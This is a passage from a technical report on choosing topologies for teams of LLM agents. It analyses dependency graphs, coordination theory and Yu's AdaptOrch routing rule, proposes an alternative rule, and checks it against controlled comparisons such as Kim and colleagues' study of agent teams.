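The three research subtasks can be coupled even though the graph has no arrows between them. Suppose the first agent records a price per unit before tax, the second a price per pallet including delivery, and the third a price in dollars from last year. Each report may be accurate, but the prices can't be compared as reported. The same problem arises in software when two agents each decide how to store a date, and in a long document when several agents write chapters in different styles. In all these cases, the subtasks share a decision that nobody has made, and it doesn't matter which of them runs first.

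*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities and sorts those dependencies by kind. When one activity produces something that another uses, the producer has to finish first, the product has to reach the user, and it has to be in a form the user can work with. An arrow in a dependency graph records only the order, and a builder can easily forget the other two requirements.

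Other dependencies on their list involve no producer and no user. Two activities may need the same limited resource, as when two agents run tests on one database. Two activities may also have to happen at the same time, or never at the same time, as with two edits to one file. Malone and Crowston also describe a "shared-characteristics dependency", as when several people want a new rug for their common office. Nobody has to go first, and one rug will serve everyone, but they have to agree on the colour. The price format in the supplier example is a dependency of this kind.

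Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*, apply the 1994 definition to teams of software agents and robots, where the dependencies determine who has to coordinate with whom. They add that dependence can pass along a chain. If A depends on B and B depends on C, settling a problem between A and B may also require C.

The design structure matrix, a table engineers have long used, can record both kinds of link. It lists the subtasks in the same order down the side and across the top, and a mark in a cell means that the row's subtask depends on the column's. In the version below, "S" stands for a shared decision.

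| | Criteria | A | B | C | Compare | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | – | | | | | |
| Supplier A | 0.3 | – | S | S | | |
| Supplier B | 0.3 | S | – | S | | |
| Supplier C | 0.3 | S | S | – | | |
| Compare | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | |
| Write | | | | | 1.0 | – |

The numbers all lie below the diagonal, so the subtasks can run in the order listed. Each S mark appears on both sides of the diagonal because neither subtask in the pair has to precede the other. Yu's mean excludes the S marks because it counts only arrows.

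There are two good ways to remove the S marks. One is to settle the price format along with the criteria, before the research starts. The shared decision then becomes part of an ordinary arrow, and its label should rise to 0.7 because the researchers can no longer do without it. The other is to divide the task differently. If one agent looks up prices for all three suppliers, another delivery times and a third reliability, a single agent sets the price format. The width is still 3, but three agents now have to navigate each supplier's website. Raveendran and colleagues describe a similar finding from research on human teams and modular products, where managers can raise or lower the interdependence between subtasks by dividing the same work differently.

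Dividing a task rarely removes every link between its parts. The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, almost regardless of the other rooms. Over several days the temperature evens out across the whole building, and by then one thermometer per room is enough.

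By analogy, agents on a team could each work alone for a while and then exchange short summaries, much as one temperature reading can describe a whole room. Weak coupling may also matter more in longer jobs, because small mismatches have time to spread. If the links between parts of the task are as strong as the links within them, a summary will leave out too much.

### Work that goes back and forth

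Yu's graphs can't contain loops, since a loop would mean that two subtasks each have to finish before the other can start. But real work often returns to finished subtasks. For example, an agent comparing the suppliers may notice that nobody set a criterion for warranty terms, and the criteria and all three reports then have to be revised.

In 1967, the sociologist James D. Thompson distinguished three types of interdependence, the scale that Victor and Blackburn later criticized. In their summary, units with pooled interdependence pass no work to each other and contribute separately to the whole. With sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input. With reciprocal interdependence, work passes back and forth, so each unit's output comes back to it through the others. Raveendran and colleagues add that pooled work needs only common rules and procedures, while reciprocal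 work needs feedback and mutual adjustment, the most demanding kind of coordination.

The supplier reports are pooled work and need a rule such as a common template. The arrows in the graph mark sequential work. For reciprocal work, a builder can either merge the subtasks and give them to one agent or unroll the loop into rounds, such as research, comparison, further research and final comparison. Unrolling restores a valid graph but lengthens the critical path. A second round of ten minutes' research and ten minutes' comparison extends the path from 70 to 90 minutes.

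Thompson also proposed an order for grouping jobs, listed in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019). Organizations first group reciprocally dependent positions, then sequentially dependent ones, and finally group the rest by similarity so that standard rules can cover them. Applied to agents, this would mean keeping back-and-forth work inside one context, keeping closely linked sequential steps together where the context window allows, and delegating the rest with a template. This is a sensible default, but Thompson was writing about human departments, so it remains a hypothesis for agents.

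### How wrong the graph can be

In *AdaptOrch*, a model draws the graph. It is prompted to list the subtasks, with the inputs each one needs from the others, an estimate of its tokens and a coupling label. For bug fixes, the prompt also includes instructions to maximize parallelism and to add a dependency only when the meaning requires it. Yu reports an average width of about 3.4 on a set of bug fixes, and attributes it to finding the files, understanding the context and writing the patch concurrently. But an agent can't patch a file until it has been found, so part of that width probably comes from the prompt.

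Yu acknowledges that a poor decomposition damages every later step and that his coupling estimates are approximate. The estimates may still carry some information, because the share of bugs fixed fell from 52.6% to 50.3% when he replaced the estimate on every arrow with 0.5. But 0.5 never counts as high coupling, so the change also switched off part of his routing rule, and it's unclear how much of the drop came from losing the estimates.

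A single wrong arrow can change the measures a great deal:

| Supplier graph | Critical path | Width | Mean coupling | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 70 | 3 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| Arrow from supplier C to comparison left out | 50 | 3 | 0.55 | 2.20 |
| Needless arrow (0.3) from supplier A to supplier C | 90 | 2 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| Supplier C split into two independent 20-minute halves | 50 | 4 | 0.56 | 2.20 |

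Leaving out an arrow makes the task look better suited to a team. The second row has the same predicted speed-up as the fourth, but only because the comparison starts without the report on supplier C. The mean coupling is nearly the same in every row, so it doesn't help to spot the error.

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) examines how a model's graph can fail and which failures software can catch. Its proposed system, Graph Harness, checks each subtask's inputs and outputs against a written contract. If a missing arrow causes a subtask to start with incomplete input, the check fails and a recovery procedure begins. The check doesn't detect needless arrows or subtasks that are too large or too small, because the graph is still valid and the job only takes longer than it should. A contract for the comparison could require three reports, but it would catch the mismatched prices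 only if someone had also specified the currency and the unit.

Models seem to be better at listing subtasks than at linking them. In *OrchBench* (2026), which evaluates plans for teams of agents, the generated graphs mostly covered the content of the task. Their main weaknesses were overlapping subtasks and poor dependencies, and larger graphs had more of both. The benchmark also tested whether a generated graph of 500 subtasks helps an agent do the work. Accuracy rose from 20% to 30%, but that is only one more success in ten tasks and could easily be chance.

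The benchmark's standard for a good graph is also questionable. It requires at least N − 1 arrows for N subtasks, enough to connect them all, so the dinner example, with four subtasks and two arrows, would fail.

*Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) scores the two skills separately, which makes sense because they differ. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model proposed. A plan with all six supplier subtasks, five of the seven arrows and one false arrow would score 1.0 for subtasks and 0.77 for dependencies.

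### Checking a graph before and after a run

The most concrete evidence that one subtask depends on another is that its input matches the other's output. *HyperAgent* (2026) adds a dependency to its graph only when the declared output of one tool links to the declared input of another. This should prevent many invented dependencies, but it can't reveal those that come from a shared style or an unsettled design decision, since these don't appear in tool declarations.

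For a coding task, a builder can do something similar by listing, for each subtask, the files it will read, the files it will change and the functions it expects other subtasks to provide. If one subtask reads what another writes, the graph should have an arrow between them. If two subtasks write the same file, they are coupled regardless of what the graph shows, and either one agent should do both or two agents should take turns.

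Getting a second opinion on the graph also takes little effort. *When Tools Fail* (2026) built its benchmark by starting from a dependency graph, having one model write a user's request to match it, and having another reconstruct the dependencies from the request alone. It kept a task only if the two graphs agreed. A builder can similarly have two models, or a model and a colleague, draw the graph separately, and then check every arrow that only one of them drew. If both are models, agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may miss the same dependencies.

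After a run, the log shows what the agents actually used. *GRADE* (2026) turns such logs into graphs and marks each dependency as observed in the log, declared through extra logging, or inferred from an assumption. On three of six collections, adding the recovered dependencies improved predictions of which runs would fail, though the gain varied with the prediction method and the sample of tasks. The labels are useful even without the predictions, because an inferred dependency deserves less trust than an observed one.

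Mieczkowski and colleagues saw three problems when agents chose their own subtasks: two agents wrote to the same file at once, an agent overwrote a teammate's earlier file, or an agent started a subtask before the work it depended on existed. The dependencies in that experiment were known, and the agents still collided. In a real project, where no one has the true dependency graph, the same events in a log are a good reason to look for a missing dependency.

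The single-agent runs from the baseline test are the best place to start, because the builder has already done them. Their logs show how long each subtask took and which earlier results the agent went back to. If the agent reopened the report on supplier A while researching supplier C, the graph may be missing a link between the two.

Even a careful graph can go out of date during the job. Raveendran and colleagues point out that organizations now often can't know the structure of their work in advance, because new tasks appear while people are doing existing ones. If research on supplier C shows that all its parts come from supplier A, the two are no longer separate options, and the remaining subtasks and the arrows between them have to change.

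## Turning the measurements into a choice of topology

After measuring a dependency graph's width and coupling, a builder still needs a rule for choosing a topology. Yu published a complete one in February 2026. It applies five tests in a fixed order, each comparing one or two measures with a threshold, and is simple enough to work through by hand. On some ordinary tasks, however, the rule starts subtasks before their inputs exist. The accompanying experiment also supports a much smaller benefit than Yu claims in the abstract.

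### Yu's rule, test by test

The rule first calculates the parallelism ratio r, which is the width divided by the number of subtasks |V|:

r = ω / |V|

It then goes through these tests and stops at the first one that applies:

1. The graph has no arrows: use the parallel topology.
2. The width is 1: use the sequential topology.
3. The mean coupling is above 0.6 and there are more than five subtasks: use a lead agent.
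4. The ratio r is above 0.5 and the mean coupling is 0.6 or less: use the parallel topology.
5. Anything else: use the layered topology.

The first two tests are sound except where subtasks share decisions that the arrows don't show. With a width of 1, every subtask comes either before or after every other, so only one order is possible. The third test assigns closely coupled work to a lead agent if the task is large enough to justify one.

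The supplier task has six subtasks, seven arrows, a width of 3 and a mean coupling of 0.57. It doesn't meet the first two tests because it has arrows and its width isn't 1. It doesn't meet the third because its coupling is just under 0.6, or the fourth because its ratio of width to subtasks is exactly 0.5, not above it. That leaves layered stages: the criteria, then the three suppliers together, then the comparison, then the writing. The stages take 70 minutes, the same as the critical path.

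The rule reaches this answer only because the printed algorithm uses a strict inequality. Yu's text explains the 0.5 threshold as "at least half" of the subtasks. Under that wording, the supplier task would pass the fourth test and all six subtasks would start at once.

To set the coupling threshold, Yu tried values from 0.3 to 0.8 on 15% of the tasks and kept 0.6. The paper reports no such search for the other two thresholds. Average accuracy changed little between 0.5 and 0.7, but moving the threshold within that range can still change the topology chosen for a single task. At 0.5, for example, the supplier task would go to a lead agent.

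The algorithm also computes the critical path in its first line but never uses it. If supplier C took 400 minutes instead of 40, the maximum speed-up would fall from 1.57 to 1.09, but the rule would still recommend a team.

### Two small changes to the supplier task

If the builder rates the three links from the criteria to the research 0.7 instead of 0.3, the mean coupling rises to 0.74, which triggers the third test. The company then gets a lead agent, even though the work hasn't changed.

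With the original labels restored and a fourth supplier added, there are seven subtasks and the width is 4, so the ratio is 4/7, or 0.57. The mean coupling is 5.0/9, or 0.56. The fourth test applies, so under the rule everything runs in parallel. The comparison agent then starts before there are any reports to compare, and another agent writes the recommendation before the comparison exists.

More suppliers make no difference. With n suppliers, the two measures are

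r = n / (n + 3) and γ = (n + 1) / (2n + 1)

From four suppliers on, the ratio stays above 0.5 and the coupling stays below 0.6, however many the company adds. The fourth test goes wrong because the width describes only part of the graph. A ratio of 4/7 means that four of the seven subtasks can run side by side, and the other three may still have to wait. (If the merged outputs disagree too much, the system adds 0.2 to the coupling and routes the task again, which here would bring in a lead agent, but only after a full wasted run.)

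This probably happened in the experiment too, where the router sent 24% of the bug fixes to the parallel topology. The steps of a bug fix depend on each other, from finding the files to verifying the patch. Either the graphs had arrows for these dependencies and the parallel topology didn't enforce them, or the model that drew the graphs left the arrows out. In both cases, one agent would have been verifying a patch while another was still writing it.

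### What the experiment measured

Yu used five models of similar ability that are now well behind the frontier: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (500 real software bugs), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and HotpotQA (500 questions that require facts from several documents). HotpotQA's score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

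| Method | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | HotpotQA | Tokens per bug, thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one call | 42.8 | 46.2 | 68.3 | 12.3 |
| Always parallel | 47.3 | 44.1 | 72.8 | 52.1 |
| Always sequential | 45.6 | 50.3 | 69.1 | 48.9 |
| Three layers of mixed models | 48.1 | 49.8 | 71.6 | 84.6 |
| One model sampled repeatedly, with a vote | 51.5 | 52.3 | 75.5 | 43.2 |
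| AdaptOrch | 52.6 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 41.8 |

The gains over the best fixed design in the table are 4.5, 2.8 and 3.6 points, or about 9%, 6% and 5%. The abstract gives the improvement over fixed topologies as 12 to 23%, but those percentages are relative to the first row, a single model called once.

The table also omits the most relevant fixed design, a team that always works in layered stages. Yu tested one separately on SWE-bench, and it scored 49.8, so choosing a topology for each task added 2.8 points. Replacing the merging step with plain concatenation lowered the score by 5.5 points, about twice as much. A builder with limited time should therefore work on the merging step before working on how to choose a topology for each task.

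Repeated sampling is the fairest comparison, because it uses about the same number of tokens as AdaptOrch. It recovered 8.7 of the 9.8 points AdaptOrch gained on SWE-bench, 6.1 of 6.9 on GPQA and 7.2 of 8.1 on HotpotQA, or about 89% each time. Yu attributes the remaining point or so to routing, but AdaptOrch also divides the tasks, draws on several models and has its own merging step, so routing may account for only part of it. On GPQA the remaining difference is 0.8 points, less than two questions. As in Tran and Kiela's tests, most of the team's advantage disappears once one model gets the same amount of compute.

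The weak first row also makes the experiment hard to apply today, because it comes from a model called once rather than an agent that can search a codebase, run tests and try again. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% in a simple single-agent program, and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scores 93.0% at four cents per bug. A different topology could add at most 3 points to the first score and 7 to the second.

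Yu also compared the router with an "oracle" that tries all four topologies on each task and keeps the best. The paper reports agreement on 567 of 698 tasks, or 81.2%, but the cells of the table add up to 677, and neither total matches the stated test set, which should contain about 1,018 tasks. The router picks layered stages for 99 of the 677 tasks, about 15%, whereas another table gives an average of about 50%, so the two tables can't describe the same runs. The oracle is also a loose standard, because a bug fix either passes or fails and several topologies will often tie for best.

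Some of the results support looking at the shape of the graph. When Yu grouped tasks by shape, AdaptOrch gained 12.6 points over the single call on wide, shallow graphs and 3.8 on chains, which is consistent with teams helping more on parallel work. But within each group Yu compared AdaptOrch only with the single call, so we can't tell from these results which topology was best for each shape.

### Does topology matter more than the choice of model?

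The theoretical part of Yu's paper argues that topology becomes more important than the choice of model as models become more alike. It states this as a lower bound on a ratio of variances:

Var(topology) / Var(model) ≥ (ω − 1)² (1 − γ)² / (4ε²k)

Here ε is the largest difference between the models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is the number of subtasks. For typical coding tasks, Yu uses a width of 3.4, a coupling of 0.35, five subtasks and an ε of 0.05. These values give a bound of about 49, so the choice of topology would cause nearly fifty times as much variance as the choice of model.

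The argument has to get from speed to quality. It starts from the reversed speed-up bound and then assumes a minimum difference in quality between fully parallel and fully sequential runs:

ΔQ ≥ C (ω − 1)(1 − γ), with C = 1/2

For the typical coding task, this gives an assumed difference of 0.78, or 78 points out of 100. The measured differences between the fixed parallel and fixed sequential runs were 1.7 points on SWE-bench, 6.2 on GPQA and 3.7 on HotpotQA. For a task with a width of 5 and the same coupling, the assumed difference would be 1.3, which is more than the whole scale.

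Even the 1.7 points aren't purely an effect of topology, because the parallel runs rotated among three models while the sequential runs used only GPT-4o-mini. Yu supports the assumption by citing losses of 4.7 to 8.3 points when the system can't adapt its topology, but the cited table shows a loss of 2.8 points.

The constant C is another problem, because the formal statement only requires C to be at least 1/(4k), which is 0.05 for five subtasks. With that value, the quality difference is 0.078, and Yu's formulas for the two variances give a ratio of about 0.6, so topology would matter less than the model.

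The ratio grows without limit as ε approaches zero, but so would the same ratio for anything else that affects the score. If every model performs identically, even the wording of the prompt matters more than the choice of model. Also, the evidence that the five models are so similar comes from four benchmarks that the experiment did not use.

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* allows a direct check because it tested five models with the same set of topologies. Four of the topologies were fixed: independent answers combined by a mechanical rule, three specialists with a summarizer, a chain of answers and critiques, and two rounds of debate. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average over five benchmarks.

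| Model | Worst fixed topology | Best fixed topology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.1 | 58.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.8 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.4 | 66.8 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.6 | 66.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4 | 68.2 | 1.8 |

Within a single fixed topology, the weakest and strongest models were 8 to 18 points apart, so across the whole set the model mattered more than the topology. But Yu's claim is about similar models, and the two DeepSeek models are a fair test of it. They were 1.5 to 2.0 points apart in every fixed topology, and changing the topology moved each model's score by 1.8 points. The two choices therefore mattered about equally, far from a ratio of fifty to one. The agents in these teams mostly worked on the same whole question, so the figures apply only loosely to teams that divide a task.

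A fifth design, in which a small model picks the next role at each step, did better with every model. It raised the weakest model to 65.5 and the strongest to 70.1. But it also used a different set of roles, written for each benchmark, and these may explain part of the gain.

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) reports much larger effects for teams modelled on seven historical governments. On the benchmark PinchBench, the best and worst governments were 45 to 61 points apart, depending on the model. Switching models had just as large an effect, moving a single government's score by 21 to 75 points. The best design also changed with the model. A team based on Tang China, in which a reviewer can send plans back, was the best for MiniMax M2.5 at 88.2% and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash at 27.2%.

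Part of this spread must come from something other than topology. With Kimi K2.5, the team based on the Mongol Empire succeeded on 67.3% of tasks and the one based on the Soviet party-state on 8.7%. Both teams are plain chains without a reviewer, one with seven stages and the other with six. The prompts, which give each agent a persona from its government, probably explain much of the difference.

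*AgentCollabBench* (2026), which tests behaviour such as whether information survives being passed through a team, finds that the effects of topology are comparable in size to those of the model. These results suggest choosing the model first and then testing topologies with it, because a ranking obtained with another model may not hold. None of the results justifies treating topology as the dominant choice.

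### Choosing by cost and waiting time

Yu's rule takes no account of what a team costs or how much time it saves. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *The Orchestrator Bottleneck*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, treat the choice as an optimization problem: given the dependencies, find the strategy with the lowest weighted sum of cost and latency. In its simplest form, such a sum is

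J = C + v × T

where C is the cost of the run, T the waiting time in minutes and v what a minute is worth to the user. Suppose one agent does the supplier task for $4 in 110 minutes, and a layered team does it for $12 in 70, a price ratio close to what Lyu and colleagues measured for coding. The team's extra $8 buys 40 minutes. It is worth paying if an hour of waiting costs the company more than $12.

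*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) points out that every agent adds to the cost, but only the agents on the critical path determine the waiting time. The research on supplier A has slack, so the company could give it to a cheaper, slower model.

Shi and colleagues also require a minimum average accuracy S₀, so that their system can't save time by dropping work that matters:

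minimize E[λₜT + λ꜀C], subject to E[S] ≥ S₀

The two λ values are the weights on time and cost, S is the score on a task, and E is the average over tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the system averaged 93.7% in 11.7 seconds per problem, while an earlier system that also learns its topologies averaged 93.4% in 48.1 seconds. A builder who chooses a topology by hand needs the same kind of minimum score, and the single-agent baseline is a natural place to set it.

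In *The Orchestrator Bottleneck*, Paul and Nandy choose among a chain, parallel agents, and a hierarchy in which several lead agents each manage a cluster of dependent subtasks. Their thresholds depend on dependency depth, the relative cost of the agents and the degree of parallelism. Compared with a fixed chain, their system cut costs by 33% on document processing, 28% on compliance review and 42% on incident triage. The largest quality loss was 0.6 percentage points according to their slides and 0.7 according to the abstract.

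A fixed chain is a weak baseline for work that can run in parallel, and a single agent would probably be harder to beat on cost. Analysing the graph took less than 1% of the time for each request, but always running in parallel was still fastest on the highly parallel tasks. A builder whose jobs are all like that can skip the selection step. Paul and Nandy also found that a hierarchy lost its advantage once coordination used more than about 15% of the tokens, which is easy to check in a log.

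The most usable test of whether running in parallel saves time comes from Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*. They apply it separately to each stage of a layered plan. A stage should run in parallel only if

Σ τᵢ > max τᵢ + C(explore) + C(align)

The left side is the time one agent needs to do the stage's subtasks in turn. The right side is the sum of the time the longest subtask takes, the time agents spend rediscovering what the lead already knew, and the time needed to make their outputs consistent. For the three suppliers, the left side is 80 minutes and the longest subtask takes 40, so running the subtasks in parallel saves time if the two kinds of overhead total less than 40 minutes.

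When Lin and colleagues dropped this test and ran every independent subtask in parallel, output on four writing and analysis projects fell by 32%, from 42.9 to 29.1 words per second. This measure is crude because it rewards long documents, but the result is still strong evidence that independent subtasks shouldn't always run in parallel.

The subtasks are measured in predicted output tokens because models are poor at predicting how long a subtask will take. Over 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time. A builder who has run the single-agent baseline doesn't need either prediction, because the logs contain the actual times.

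To allow for errors in the estimates, SquidAgent runs a stage in parallel only if the left side is more than 1.9 times the right. This margin is very strict, because two subtasks of equal length can never reach a ratio above 2, even with no overhead, so they would almost always run one after the other. The supplier research would run in parallel only if the overhead stayed below about two minutes. Lin and colleagues chose 1.9 after varying the margin on only one of their nine evaluation tasks, a mathematics reference book whose four appendices refer to each other, so there is little reason to adopt it for other tasks. With measured times, a smaller margin should be enough.

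### A rule that follows every arrow

This report derives the rule below from Yu's measures, the test in *SquidAgent* and the grouping principle from organization theory. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It differs from Yu's rule mainly in starting no subtask before its inputs exist and in using the strongest coupling instead of the mean.

1. Settle shared decisions, such as the price format, in an early subtask. If that is impossible, treat the subtasks that share the decision as critically coupled.
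2. Put subtasks in the same group, for one agent to do, if their coupling is 1.0 or if work passes back and forth between them. If a path of arrows leaves a group and returns to it, add the subtasks on that path to the group. Otherwise two groups would each have to wait for the other.
3. Find κ, the strongest coupling on any arrow between two different groups: κ = max c(u,v), for u and v in different groups.
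4. Start a group only when every group with an arrow into it has finished. If several groups are ready, run them at the same time only if the longest one plus the overhead takes less time than doing them in turn.
5. Choose the topology from the table.

| Groups after step 2 | Topology |
|---|---|
| One group, or no step where running in parallel saves time or needs a separate context | One agent |
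| Several groups with no arrows between them | Parallel |
| A chain of groups that need separate contexts | Sequential |
| Some groups in parallel and some waiting, with κ at 0.7 or less | Layered |
| κ still at 1.0, or a plan that is likely to change during the work | Lead agent, following the same arrows |

κ can still be 1.0 after step 2 if a group is too large for one context window, or if keeping it together would remove the parallelism the builder wants. The builder then has to split the group, and a lead agent can compare the halves while the work continues.

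The fourth step uses scheduling from existing systems. In *WorkflowOps* (2026), subtasks in the same layer run in parallel, and each later subtask receives the results of the ones it depends on. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* works through an idealized bug fix with ten subtasks in six rounds. Two searches run in parallel, followed by two parallel reads. The system tries two alternative patches only after an agent has analysed the cause. The documentation update runs alongside the patches because it doesn't need their results.

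In the supplier task, the comparison and the recommendation have a coupling of 1.0, so one agent does both. Combining them leaves five groups and removes a handoff. The strongest coupling between groups is 0.7, and the rule gives layered stages. The critical path is still 70 minutes.

| Supplier task | Yu's rule | Rule derived here |
|---|---|---|
| As drawn | Layered | Layered |
| Links into the research rated 0.7 | Lead agent | Layered |
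| Fourth supplier added | Parallel | Layered |

The debatable label no longer affects the choice, because the links into the comparison were already at 0.7. Adding a fourth supplier that takes 20 minutes raises the total work to 130 minutes but leaves the critical path at 70. Three agents are enough to finish in 70 minutes, since one can research two of the shorter suppliers while another works on supplier C.

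A builder could still mislabel the link between the comparison and the recommendation as 0.7. They would then go to separate agents, which adds a handoff, but the recommendation would still wait for the comparison. A missing arrow does more damage, because the fourth step can enforce only the dependencies in the graph. It is therefore more useful to look for missing arrows than to deliberate between 0.3 and 0.7.

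## Checking the choice against controlled comparisons

Nobody has tested as a whole the rule that follows every arrow, but several experiments have given the same tasks to differently organized teams, and we can check parts of the rule against their results. The largest, by Kim and colleagues, covers 260 configurations in its 2026 version, each combining a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. It compared a single agent with independent agents, a lead agent with subagents, a debate among equals, and a "hybrid" in which the lead agent's subagents also exchange messages. Each team had three working agents, plus a lead if the design called for one. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the frontier.

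Kim and colleagues gave all arrangements the same prompts and tools and intended each to have the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Independent | Lead agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
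| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |

### Why financial analysis gained and crafting lost

On Finance-Agent, the lead-agent team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent, a gain of 28 points. The team may have done better because it researched more broadly, judging from the logs. In Kim and colleagues' example, a single agent searched for merger news, then company filings, and spent its next five turns following up one lead at a time, so its research was too narrow. The lead agent gave regulation and news to one subagent, filings to a second and operational effects to a third, then combined their reports.

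On PlanCraft, every team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid, and crafting. The lead-agent team assigned one subagent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, and a third to craft. Looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two subagents only used up tokens.

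The rule that follows every arrow gives the right answer in both examples. The crafting steps form a chain that doesn't need separate contexts, so one agent should do them. The three financial investigations are independent, but the synthesis needs all three, so the rule calls for layered stages. The rounds of a lead-agent team come fairly close to those stages. Still, agreeing with two known results is a weak test, particularly when the graphs come from short excerpts of the logs.

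Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 instead of measuring width or coupling, and suggested that teams help below about 0.40. But Finance-Agent, the best case for teams, scores 0.41, and PlanCraft, the worst, scores 0.42, so the score doesn't separate them. SWE-bench Verified scores 0.26, yet every team did worse than a single agent there. The score also depends partly on how much teams hurt performance, so using it to predict that harm is circular.

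The financial result is also weaker evidence for a lead agent than the 28-point gain suggests, because independent agents gained 20 points when software joined their outputs together. Most of the improvement came from broader coverage, and supervision can account for at most the other eight points. Each agent was limited to ten steps per question, so a single agent allowed more steps might also have covered more.

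### Small gains and losses on the other benchmarks

Compared with a single agent, debate raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus by 9% and on Workbench by 6%, while a lead agent made almost no difference to either. Independent agents scored about a third lower than the single agent on BrowseComp-Plus. On SWE-bench Verified, all four teams scored lower, by 2% to 15%. On Terminal-Bench, independent agents scored 2% higher and the lead-agent team scored 19% lower. Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, teams scored 0.3% lower than the single agent.

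The last two benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so a single score can be off by about 20 points either way. Averages over several models vary less, but the small losses on SWE-bench Verified could still be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss on Terminal-Bench to the benchmark having only two tools, which leaves a lead agent little to organize. They also argue that many tools increase the overhead of coordination, as on Workbench, which has 16. Each of the six benchmarks has a different number of tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tool count from the effects of other differences between the benchmarks.

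### Overhead and amplified errors

Overhead in this study is the number of extra turns a team takes relative to a single agent. The success rates below are close to the averages over the four larger benchmarks, excluding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

| Measure | One agent | Independent | Lead agent | Debate | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
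| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |
| Success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Task-level error amplification | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 is a measure of trace-level amplification, an estimate, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agents already failed on 53% of tasks.

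Task-level amplification compares the wrong answers directly. It divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

A = (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18 for independent agents

The last row of the table applies this formula to Kim and colleagues' success rates. They give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3, but only the independent team falls within it. By this measure, a lead agent has almost no effect on the number of failures.

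Another problem with the trace-level figure is that it is by far the highest for independent agents, although it is supposed to capture coordination failures. These agents exchange no messages and have no coordination failures under the paper's own classification of errors. Without a clearer account of what the figure counts, it is a poor reason to choose one topology over another.

The classification itself is better evidence that checking helps. Single agents omitted facts they had already established at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 8% for teams with a lead agent and 24% for independent agents. Contradictions occurred at a rate of 12% to 19% for single agents and 9% with a lead agent. Coordination failures were more common in the hybrid team, at 12%, than under a plain lead agent, at 2%. Although the lead-agent teams made fewer omissions and contradictions, they had the same success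 rate as single agents and took nearly four times as many turns.

### The 45% threshold

The best-known advice from the study is to stop adding agents once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues derive this from an equation fitted to all 260 results. Two of its terms give the effect of the number of agents: a coefficient of 0.040, and another of −0.236 that applies in proportion to the single-agent baseline. The two cancel out when

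P* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

This puts the threshold at 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of roughly 45%. But the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second is held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The benchmark averages include exceptions in both directions. The lead-agent team lost 19% on Terminal-Bench from a baseline of 34%, and independent agents lost 35% on BrowseComp-Plus from a baseline of 32%. Debate gained 6% on Workbench from a baseline of 63%. Newer coding agents also improved on some of Lyu and colleagues' hard tasks, starting from much higher baselines.

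Kim and colleagues report that the threshold matched the results for 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Their scores reproduce this figure if a match means that at least one of the four teams beat a single agent scoring below 45%, or that none beat a single agent scoring 45% or above. With only 20 tasks per combination, the best of four teams will often beat a low baseline by luck.

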